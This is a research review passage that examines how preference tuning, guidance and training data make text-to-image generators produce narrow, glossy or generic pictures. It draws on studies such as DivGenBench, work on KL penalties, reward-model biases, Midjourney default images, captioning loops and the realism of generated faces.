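The most detailed measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who call the problem "preference mode collapse". They tuned FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open image model, with HPS-v2.1 as the reward. To measure variety, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four measures:

- Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated faces, taken from a face-recognition network. A lower score means more varied faces.
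- Style coverage matches each generated picture to the real painting closest to it in style, and estimates how much of a large collection of paintings the generator could reach in this way. It then divides the result by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
- Layout variety compares the positions of objects in several pictures made from the same prompt. It is 1 minus their average overlap.
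- Photographic variance adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures.

The table compares FLUX with four tuned versions. DanceGRPO and SRPO are other tuning methods, and the last row is Chen and colleagues' own.

| Generator | HPS-v2.1 reward | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
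| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| Corrected reward | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety. Style coverage fell by three quarters, photographic variance fell by more than half, and the generated faces became more alike.

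Of the four scores, only the layout score measures narrowing in the strict sense, because it alone compares pictures made from the same prompt. It fell by about 31 percent. The other three pool pictures from prompts that ask for different things, such as a Rococo painting or a dimly lit scene, so a low score means that the generator treated different requests much the same way. For example, the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO versions produced nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people, and kept their usual lighting when the prompt asked for "low key" or "black and white". Flow-GRPO's score on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions, also fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

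People noticed the difference. Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators 80 sets of pictures from the five generators and asked which generator best delivered the requested variety. Random choices would give each generator 20 percent of the votes. For variety in tone, untuned FLUX received 26.7 percent, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. For variety in style, FLUX received 18.2 percent and Flow-GRPO 8.6 percent.

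#### Two methods that kept variety

SRPO increased the variety of faces, styles and layouts, though it reduced photographic variance. This is weak evidence that reward training can preserve variety, because SRPO ended with a lower HPS-v2.1 score than FLUX had at the start. Chen and colleagues also ran SRPO for only its recommended 20 training steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO.

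They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward for a glossy picture, bringing the score closer to human judgment. For their own method, they trained a fixed shift in the prompt's embedding instead of choosing such words by hand, and used the shifted prompt to calculate the reward. The generator tuned with this reward gained a little more than half as much HPS-v2.1 reward as Flow-GRPO, and it was more varied than FLUX on all four measures. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, 20 evaluators chose its picture as the best of the five 48.2 percent of the time.

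This method also tuned the generator for only 20 steps, so its variety could have come from the short training. To check whether the correction works in longer training, Chen and colleagues added it to DanceGRPO without changing that method's other settings. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and photographic variance from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the levels of untuned FLUX. But the HPS-v2.1 score rose only to 0.319, an increase of less than a fifth of DanceGRPO's usual gain.

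The correction may therefore work partly by weakening the reward's effect on the generator. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues trained the shift to give FLUX's own pictures high scores. If a generator already scores well, training should change it less, much as it would under a KL penalty.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler change. They added the original CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, to the HPS-v2.1 reward. This raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133, and its faces were no more alike than those of untuned FLUX. Layout variety and photographic variance were still lower than FLUX's, but by less than with HPS-v2.1 alone.

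### Penalties for moving away from the original generator

A KL penalty can prevent much of the loss of variety with only a small reduction in reward. Liu and colleagues tuned another open model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on PickScore with and without the penalty. Without it, the score rose from 21.72 to 23.41, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. With it, the score reached 23.31, about 94 percent of the gain, and the pictures stayed varied. Training with the penalty took longer. They showed the difference in variety through sample pictures but did not measure it.

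The penalty is easy to compute for these generators. At each step, the generator moves the noisy picture to a predicted position and adds random noise. The penalty for that step is the squared distance between the tuned and reference models' predictions, divided by twice the variance of the noise. This distance is the same whichever model comes first, so the usual penalty and its reverse differ only in which model produces the noisy pictures used for the comparison.

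Liu and colleagues also trained the generator on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a picture contains the right number of objects. Without a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but an automatic measure of picture quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, GenEval still reached 0.95 and quality stayed at 4.01. They report that the checkable rewards reduced quality, while PickScore reduced variety. However, they measured only quality in the runs with checkable rewards, so the results don't show whether variety fell there too.

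Chen and colleagues' results for Flow-GRPO look much worse than those of Liu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used a different generator and reward, and took their settings from a configuration for PickScore. They object that developers have to find a suitable β by trial and error, but they don't report results for different values of β. A stronger penalty might therefore have kept more of FLUX's variety.

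Other developers report similar trade-offs. *GARDO* (2025) points out that the reference model is usually worse than the model the developer wants, so a penalty for moving away from it can slow learning. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training and reports fewer pictures with plain white backgrounds while rewards stay high.

*iADD* (2026) compares methods' variety at the same reward and their reward at the same variety, a comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' results. The KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward's weaknesses but gave a worse trade-off between reward and variety than the paper's own method, which has no such penalty.

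#### Changing the divergence

In language models, replacing the usual KL penalty with another divergence has sometimes preserved more variety. The best evidence on image generators is less encouraging. In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) used a method related to DPO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, with seven divergences and tested it on 400 prompts.

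Tuning raised the average similarity between image embeddings from 0.805 to 0.845 with each of three penalties, the usual KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The lowest value for any tuned version was 0.837, so the choice of divergence made little difference to this measure.

Sun and colleagues still recommend Jensen–Shannon, because it scored highest on four automatic measures of human preference and did at least as well as the usual penalty on most measures of variety. Its lead on preference was sometimes tiny, as on PickScore, where it scored 21.64 and the usual penalty scored 21.62.

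Most of Sun and colleagues' pixel-level measures showed more variety after tuning, even as the embeddings became more alike. They suggest that the main subjects became less varied while details and textures became richer. Tuning had a similar effect on OLMo 3's stories, making the wording more varied and the meanings more alike. However, two of the image measures depend on how much information a single picture contains, so a generator that returned the same intricate picture every time would score well on both.

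### What the pictures converge on

The reward model HPS-v2.1 pushes generators towards smooth, glossy and often overexposed pictures. Chen and colleagues say that people would rate these pictures lower than the reward model does. Other automatic scores support this claim. While Flow-GRPO raised the HPS-v2.1 score by 18 percent, the score from a separate predictor of aesthetic ratings fell from 6.42 to 5.89, and PickScore hardly changed. Both scores should have risen too if the pictures had become more attractive to people.

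Other rewards lead to different looks. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) tuned models that fill in missing parts of pictures. One trained on HPSv2 produced very bright lighting, intricate detail and unnaturally vivid colours. PickScore instead favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Both reward models learned from human choices, so a universal human taste for one look cannot explain both results. But the two reward models learned from different raters comparing different pictures, and either difference could have shaped what they learned.

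Rewards that don't come from human preferences can also make pictures more uniform. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on several rewards separately. The HPS reward produced striking, oversaturated colours. A reward from an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present, and a reward for matching the prompt both produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Hong and colleagues also saw less diversity and realism under these two rewards, though they judged this by eye. A centred object on a plain background is easy to detect, so the detector reward can explain this look without any human taste for simplicity.

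All the rewards also led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and misshapen tennis rackets. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had found such faults in only one picture. HPS gave the faultless picture the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. The figure for ImageReward, another model trained on human judgments, was 68 percent, counting ties as half. These distortions are not typical of photographs, and they appear because the reward does little to discourage them.

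#### Biases towards beauty and polish

Some of the reward models' biases probably come from the people whose choices they were trained on. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that four reward models trained on human preferences, including PickScore and HPS-v2.1, gave higher scores to more attractive faces. CLIP, the starting point for many of these models, did not show this pattern, so the pattern probably arose during training on human choices. ImageReward, whose instructions to raters placed the least emphasis on personal taste, was less affected.

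Reward models can also score attractive pictures above ones that follow the prompt more closely. *Position* compared professional photographs that were deliberately harsh or unattractive with clean generated pictures of the same content. The prompt asked for the harsh style, so the photograph should have scored higher, but HPSv3, a newer version of the same reward model, strongly favoured the clean picture. The gap was larger than in tests where both pictures came from a generator, perhaps because even deliberately ugly generated pictures keep some polish.

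A preference for attractive faces differs slightly from a preference for typical ones. In the older psychological studies, raters found blends of many faces attractive, but they preferred a blend of only the most attractive faces. A generator that maximises attractiveness would produce faces that differ from the average in the same way as that preferred blend.

#### Compared with conventional text

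Tuned language models often give familiar answers, such as a stock pun about coffee or "oak" for a tree. Pictures from tuned image generators are conventional mainly in subject and composition, with an attractive face or a single object in the middle of the frame. Ordinary photographs are rarely as smooth, bright or saturated. The pictures are therefore narrow in range without being an average of photographs, and their glossy finish resembles the name Elias in generated stories in this respect.

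The look of the tuned pictures could still be typical of the generator's training data, which may contain many advertisements, digital paintings and retouched portraits. Hamilton and Mimno were able to check how common Elias was in OLMo 3's published training data. Chen and colleagues did not compare the tuned pictures with FLUX's training data or estimate how probable they were under the original model. Either measurement would help to show whether tuning had strengthened an existing tendency or moved the generator towards something rare.

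### Whether raters prefer typical pictures

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of typicality bias on Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 or a similar dataset of image preferences. Such a test would repeat the HelpSteer analysis with pairs of equally good pictures. It would be harder than with text, because an image generator does not directly give the probability of a finished picture. Liu and colleagues note that calculating this probability for a flow-matching model takes a lot of computation.

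*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) grouped the choices in Pick-a-Pic by prompt and by the pair of generators that made the pictures, and found that 14.2 percent of these comparisons were near-ties. Raters as a group had almost no preference in these cases, so even a weak taste for the familiar could change the result. But they compared only generated pictures, so their choices cannot show whether they would prefer a glossy portrait to an ordinary photograph.

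The nearest existing test concerns reward models. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built pairs of pictures in which the more prototypical one did not match the prompt. One prompt calls for an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. The correct and wrong pictures scored almost the same on automatic measures of visual quality.

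Six people judged 900 pairs of pictures, 300 each of animals, objects and people. In the pairs showing people, "prototypical" refers to social stereotypes, such as associations between nationality and wealth. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge favoured the correct picture, and the human row is based on the majority choice.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
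| Human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

A judge that could not see the difference in branches and had no preference between cats and cockroaches would be right about half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 were right much less often, which suggests they favour the prototypical picture. ImageReward was close to chance on animals and people.

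Training on human choices probably did not create this tendency, because CLIPScore, which uses CLIP without such training, did at least as badly on average. CLIP learned from captions, and people may write "animal" under pictures of cats more often than under pictures of cockroaches. In that case, a cat would match the word better regardless of which picture raters preferred. This supports the imitation view, though here the reward model imitates the captions and tuning then transfers the pattern to the generator.

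The human row does not rule out typicality bias either. Roy and colleagues asked which picture matched the prompt better. That question usually had a correct answer, so people rarely faced a tie in which the bias could affect their choice. A useful follow-up would remove the error from the wrong picture and ask people which of the two they preferred.

### Newer generators

Preference tuning has become more common over time, so some researchers have compared successive releases of image generators. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers prompted each generator with the names of 200 kinds of animals and objects, such as "goldfish" and "teapot", and generated 500 pictures of each kind. They then trained a classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on real photographs. A classifier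 trained on an equal number of real photographs was right 73.0 percent of the time.

The table shows six of the generators. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on new pictures from the same generator.

| Generator | Release | Real photographs | Same generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
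| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe a consistent decline, and the overall trend is clearly downward, but it is not steady. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the older XL version, and Lumina 2 did better than FLUX. The high figures in the last column show that the classifiers learned their training pictures well. But they had learned what teapots look like in one generator's pictures, which was a poor guide to teapots in real photographs.

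Two further measures help distinguish narrow output from unrealistic output. Density counts how many generated pictures lie close to real ones in embedding space, and coverage is the share of real pictures with a generated one nearby. Many of the generators that did badly had high density and low coverage. Their pictures clustered near some real photographs and missed many others, so their output was narrow and fairly typical. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana scored low on both measures, which suggests that their pictures had moved away from real photographs. Stable Diffusion XL often produced artistic images when the prompt did not specify a style.

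Adamkiewicz and colleagues also saw blurred or plain backgrounds and centred objects in the newer models' pictures. They used the same low guidance scale throughout, so a higher setting for newer models cannot explain the trend. More detailed prompts, written from real photographs, increased coverage and improved the classifiers, especially for generators that did badly with short prompts. These generators could therefore produce more varied pictures than they did by default. The newer models also reproduced fine textures badly, even with detailed prompts.

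*Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis, compared the style of four versions, from 1.5 to 3.5. It found weak default styles in the early versions and stronger ones in later versions, especially with short prompts. Stable Diffusion XL had a particularly strong default style, and the trend was sometimes weaker in version 3.5. Pictures that users shared online showed the opposite pattern, with more variety from models based on XL than from those based on 1.5. The thesis suggests that better control and users' many modified versions of the models could explain this.

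Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning, because the developers changed many other things between releases. Newer generators have larger networks and different training data, and they follow prompts more accurately. Some are also distilled, meaning that the developer trained them to produce a picture in a few steps instead of dozens. Distillation may matter as much as several years of other changes. Classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL were right 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.3 percent for classifiers trained on pictures from its distilled version, SDXL Turbo. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the figure fell from 28.2 to 15.0 percent with distillation.

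## Whether image generators turn generic without preference tuning

If generators without preference tuning also produce generic pictures, that tuning cannot be the whole cause. Testing this is difficult because human taste can also influence generators in other ways. Developers often choose training pictures with an automatic scorer that predicts how beautiful people will find them, and people turn up guidance because they like the results. An ideal test would use a generator without preference tuning, guidance or training data selected for beauty, but most studies use generators with at least one of these.

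### Default output and training data

If a prompt mentions a table but no material, image generators usually show a wooden one, although some can show a glass table on request. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures default variety separately from the ability to follow such requests. Its Does-It score is higher when a generator varies features such as colour and material evenly without being told to, and its Can-It score is higher when the generator produces the features specified in a prompt.

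Both scores rely on a second model that answers questions about pictures. It estimates the probability that a picture shows, for example, a metal table. The score for metal is then

score for metal = average probability of metal − average probability of the other materials

Suppose the pictures for an open prompt have average probabilities of 0.8 for wood, 0.1 for metal and 0.1 for glass. Wood scores 0.7, and metal and glass each score −0.35. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of these scores, or about 0.53 here. It would be 1 if all three materials were equally likely. When the prompt names a feature, the Can-It score is the average score of that feature.

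Teotia and colleagues applied this to 30 kinds of everyday objects and animals with 494 features. They tested FLUX.1-dev, two generations of Stable Diffusion, and a proprietary model called Flow-Int.

| Generator | Guidance scale | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Flow-Int | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
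| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

They conclude that larger models are less varied by default but better at producing what a prompt requests. Four models that also differ in training are weak evidence for an effect of size. Their Does-It scores differ by at most 0.030 at the same guidance scale, while lowering Flow-Int's guidance from 7.5 to 2.0 raised its score by 0.037. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the most varied defaults at the shared guidance scale, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on aesthetic pictures.

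One generator in the study, a version of Flow-Int, also comes close to the ideal test. It learned only from CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned pictures from the web. Teotia and colleagues describe no preference tuning or selection for beauty in its training, though it still used guidance. They scored the training pictures the same way as the generated ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were more common than wooden ones in both. A generator can therefore acquire strong defaults just by imitating its data.

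The correlation does not show whether the generator exaggerates those defaults. If it doubled every imbalance in the data, the correlation would still be perfect. The same question-answering model also scored both sets, so its errors could have raised the correlation. There were exceptions too, such as flying birds. They were fairly common in the training pictures, but the generator rarely showed one unless the prompt specified it, which copying the proportions in the data cannot explain.

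### The same picture for unrelated prompts

An image generator has to produce a picture even when it cannot interpret the prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) gave Midjourney 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten images recurred with small variations, including a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

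This experiment is weak evidence that the generator's output is narrow, because every prompt used the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. If a prompt has no effect, the same noise should produce much the same picture, even if other noise would produce very different ones. Changing the seed did produce different default images, which shared only some motifs.

The researchers then collected 757,728 pictures that Midjourney had generated from users' short prompts, mostly with random seeds. They grouped pictures with very similar embeddings and discarded groups whose prompts were too similar in wording or meaning. The remaining 4,715 groups contained just under 5 percent of the pictures. That figure depends on the thresholds and covers only prompts of up to 25 characters, so it does not measure how common default images are on Midjourney. None of the ten pictures from the first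 experiment appeared in the collection. Half of the groups contained five pictures or fewer, so the pictures had not collapsed onto a handful of images.

Many of Midjourney's default images are surreal, with women merging into birds or plants, or towns on floating islands. They may be typical of digital art, though they are not typical of photographs. Midjourney has not disclosed its training data or tuning, so we cannot tell from these images what a generator does without tuning on human preferences.

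### Little variety from different starting noise

Several recent generators return similar pictures for the same prompt even when the starting noise differs. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* shows nearly identical portraits from FLUX.1-dev for "a portrait photo of a woman", at a guidance scale of 3.5. Across a standard set of prompts, eight pictures generated from the same prompt had an average Vendi score, or effective number of different pictures, of 2.77. The researchers raised this to 3.57 without retraining the model, by pushing its internal representations of the eight pictures apart during the early denoising steps. The pictures still matched the prompt almost as well.

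Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, looked for the cause inside such models, which divide a picture into patches and hold a list of numbers for each patch. In Stable Diffusion 3, the average of these lists over all patches was very similar across 100 seeds, and most similar in the earliest steps, when the overall layout forms. Kwon and colleagues reduced this average during roughly the first fifth of the process. The table compares the result with lowering the guidance scale to 2 instead, using the 1,000 ImageNet labels as prompts. Higher recall means more variety.

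| Generator | Recall, usual settings | Recall, guidance of 2 | Recall, reduced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| SANA1.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Lowering guidance alone achieved between a third and two-thirds of the improvement. In all three models, it also brought the pictures closer to real photographs by the usual measure, FID. Guidance is therefore a large part of the cause here, but perhaps not all of it.

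Kwon and colleagues attribute the rest partly to squared error, which makes the earliest predictions nearly the same for every seed. But a perfect generator would also begin with similar predictions, as in the example with data of 0 and 10, so this similarity doesn't prove a fault. The gain in variety from reducing the average is better evidence that the models commit to a layout too early, although this change could add variety regardless of what had removed it.

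These models don't provide a clean test of preference tuning either. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 said they removed low-rated pictures from the training data and tuned versions of the model on human preferences. FLUX's developer has not published how it trained the model, and it is unclear whether SANA1.5 was preference-tuned. In this research, "pretrained" means only that the researchers did not train the models further.

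### Passing pictures and descriptions back and forth

A picture depends on both the prompt and the generator's own tendencies. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) removed the prompt's influence by running two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture, and LLaVA, a model that can caption images, described it in at most 50 words. That description became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

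The experiment used 100 starting prompts, chosen to differ as much as possible, and ran each at seven temperatures for the describer, making 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room.

The content changed quickly at first, then less after about 20 rounds. By the end, the average cosine distance between a description and its starting point was between 0.85 and 0.87. The starting prompts were about 0.90 apart, so almost nothing of the original subject remained. A higher temperature made each step more variable but hardly changed where the runs ended.

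Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. They call the result "visual elevator music". Lighthouses also appeared in about half of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from language models. The describer in this loop is also built on a language model.

The number 12 is less exact than it seems. The researchers chose the number of groups by finding the point at which adding more stopped improving the fit by much. This gave 12 groups for the combined runs but at least 14 for single temperatures, even though the combined runs include all the same endings and so cannot have fewer distinct ones. Some groups are also very broad, such as domestic scenes and food. The researchers did not report the same analysis for the starting prompts, which would have shown how much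 variety the loop removed. The pictures clearly became more alike, but the paper's description of them as "nearly identical" is too strong for a set that contains both food and cathedrals.

#### What repeated copying reveals

Psychologists have long studied human versions of this loop. In the 1930s, Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story from memory, each hearing only the previous person's version, and the stories drifted towards what the tellers expected. Researchers now use the term iterated learning for chains in which each person learns from the previous person's output. Hintze and colleagues cite a study by Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky in which people passed on mathematical relationships. Whatever relationship a chain began with, it tended to end with a rising straight line.

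Griffiths and Kalish explained this mathematically in 2007. In their model, every learner has the same prior, which is how likely they think each possibility is before they see evidence. Each learner updates the prior using the message they hear, picks a possibility at random according to the updated probabilities, and passes on a message about it. In the long run, the chain produces each possibility with a frequency equal to its prior probability, whatever the first message was.

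For example, suppose every learner expects 80 percent of buildings to be castles and 20 percent to be cottages, and a message names the right building 90 percent of the time. For a learner who hears "cottage", the weight is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a cottage and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a castle, so the learner chooses the cottage 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69 percent of the time. A learner who hears "castle" chooses the cottage only 3 percent of the time. The table shows the chance of a cottage after several rounds.

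| Rounds | Chain began with a cottage | Chain began with a castle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

The result still depends mainly on the starting point after one round, but after ten it depends only on the learners' shared expectation. A loop can therefore reveal tendencies too weak to notice in a single generation.

However, these chains do not collapse. One in five still ends with a cottage, because the learners choose in proportion to probability. Cottages would disappear permanently after one round if messages were right only 75 percent of the time and learners always chose the more probable building. Someone who heard "cottage" would then weigh 0.15 for a cottage against 0.20 for a castle and choose the castle.

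The two models in the loop don't learn between rounds, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a generator produced pictures for each caption in exactly the proportions found in a collection, and a describer produced captions for each picture in the same way. Under mild conditions, repeatedly switching between them would reproduce the whole collection in its original proportions. The starting prompt would eventually stop affecting the output, but the variety would remain. Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, works on this principle.

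If the endings are narrower than the training data, something must be sharpening or distorting the output. Guidance is an obvious candidate, since Hintze and colleagues used a scale of 7.5 and never turned it off. The 50-word limit could also remove unusual details, and the instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may favour dramatic scenes. Hintze and colleagues suspect that stock photographs and tourist pictures are too common in the training data, but they did not check this by comparing the motifs with the data.

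#### Other models and longer runs

The researchers repeated the experiment with every combination of four generators and four describers, using 40 starting prompts for each. The pictures again ended up in groups of similar images, though the groups differed slightly between combinations. The choice of describer explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed from one round to the next, compared with 0.2 percent for the choice of generator.

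These percentages may understate the generator's importance. Hintze and colleagues measured the change by comparing descriptions, which the describer writes. They also measured how fast the content changed, not which motifs it reached, so two generators whose content changed at the same speed could still end with different pictures.

Hintze and colleagues do not say whether any of the generators had preference tuning. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four, was not preference-tuned, but its developers finished its training on pictures that an automatic scorer had rated highly for beauty. The name of another, playground-v2-aesthetic, suggests that its developers aimed for attractive pictures. Human taste could also have entered through the describer, LLaVA, which learned to follow instructions partly from text written by GPT-4, a tuned chat model. The loops therefore show that generic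 pictures can appear without preference tuning of the generator, but they do not rule out an influence from human taste.

In a few runs of 1,000 rounds, which the researchers did not analyse systematically, the loop mostly kept reproducing the picture it had reached after 100 rounds but occasionally jumped to a different motif. The theory of iterated learning would lead us to expect such jumps, since a chain of castles and cottages also keeps switching between the two. A run may therefore stay at some of the 12 motifs for a long time but not permanently.

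Other loops suggest how the drift begins. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) started with the prompt "a happy day". The generator first produced a wedding photoshoot, and after more rounds the pictures showed an ordinary walk in a garden. All the pictures fitted the original prompt. A short prompt leaves most of a picture open, so the generator has to add details, and the next description includes some of them. When the researchers started from a picture instead, even long loops stayed close to it, because it already specified most of the details.

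*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that a similar loop settled almost at once. From the second round onwards, the similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75. This does not show that loops from different starting points ended with similar pictures.

### Generated faces and voices

Faces allow a more direct test of typicality, because people can judge how ordinary a face looks. Psychologists often describe faces as points in a "face-space", with the average face in the middle and distinctive faces further out. Most real faces lie fairly near the middle on any single feature.

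In 2023, Elizabeth Miller and colleagues reported that people judged faces from StyleGAN2 to be real more often than they did photographs of real people, an effect they called AI hyperrealism. People also found the generated faces more average, more familiar and less memorable. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposed explanation that training reinforces the features near the middle of face-space because they are the most common. In the paper's experiment with a newer version, StyleGAN3, people without special training or unusual skill at recognising faces identified only about 30 percent of the generated faces as fake.

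StyleGAN learns by imitating photographs, with no preference tuning, so these results would be good evidence that imitation alone can make output more typical. But a GAN can also miss rare kinds of faces, and truncation would move faces towards the average. Human judgment also affected which faces were used, because researchers had screened the generated faces for obvious errors, and a distinctive face may be more likely to look like one.

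Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found the opposite with faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. They showed 172 people 20 generated faces and 20 photographs for 2.75 seconds each. The participants classified about 74 percent of the photographs as real, but only about 43 percent of the generated faces. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much each face would stand out in a crowd. The generated faces had a mean score of 3.18 and the photographs 3.05, so the generated faces looked slightly less average.

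The type of generator is only one possible reason for the reversal. Miller and colleagues used only white faces, while Ivory and colleagues included Black, East Asian, South Asian and white faces. Firefly is also a commercial product whose tuning is not public. If it was tuned to favour attractive faces, the faces it generates could have moved away from the average, because people find average faces attractive but not the most attractive.

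Averageness may not explain why generated faces look real. Ivory and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Ivory and Sophie Nightingale, in which a face's distance from the average did not reliably predict how real it looked to people, for either GAN or diffusion faces. Generated faces could still be more average than photographed faces, but something else would have to make them convincing.

A memory experiment suggests that some generated faces resemble one another. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, showed 54 people faces from the Chicago Face Database and from Generated Photos, a website of customisable generated faces. Participants rated the generated faces more attractive, at 4.58 out of 7 compared with 3.55 for the real ones. They then saw pairs of faces and chose the one they had seen before. Overall,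 they were right 72.9 percent of the time when that face was generated and 66.6 percent when it was real.

This result depends on the other face in the pair, so it may not contradict the claim that generated faces are less memorable.

| Face seen before | Other face | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| Generated | Generated | 65.5% |
| Generated | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | Generated | 58.2% |

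In mixed pairs, people chose the generated face about 61 percent of the time, although it was correct in only half of them. This tendency accounts for the overall advantage. When both faces were of the same kind, people remembered the real ones better. The generated faces may therefore have been harder to tell apart from one another, which would be narrowing in the strict sense. People could still often distinguish them from photographs, classifying both kinds correctly about 65 percent of the time.

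Generated voices have not shown the same effect as StyleGAN2 faces. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared recordings of 40 people with two kinds of ElevenLabs voices: clones of those speakers, and new generic voices that matched them only in sex, accent and approximate age. The clones could sound as real as the human recordings, but neither kind of generated voice sounded more real than the recordings. Participants in a study by Ivory and colleagues rated the same recordings and clones as equally distinctive, at 3.21 and 3.22 out of 5.

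A voice clone is a poor test of whether a generator favours the typical, because it is meant to copy one person's voice, including whatever makes it unusual. The generic voices are more like generated faces that depict no real person. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners how real, trustworthy and dominant these voices sounded, but not how average.
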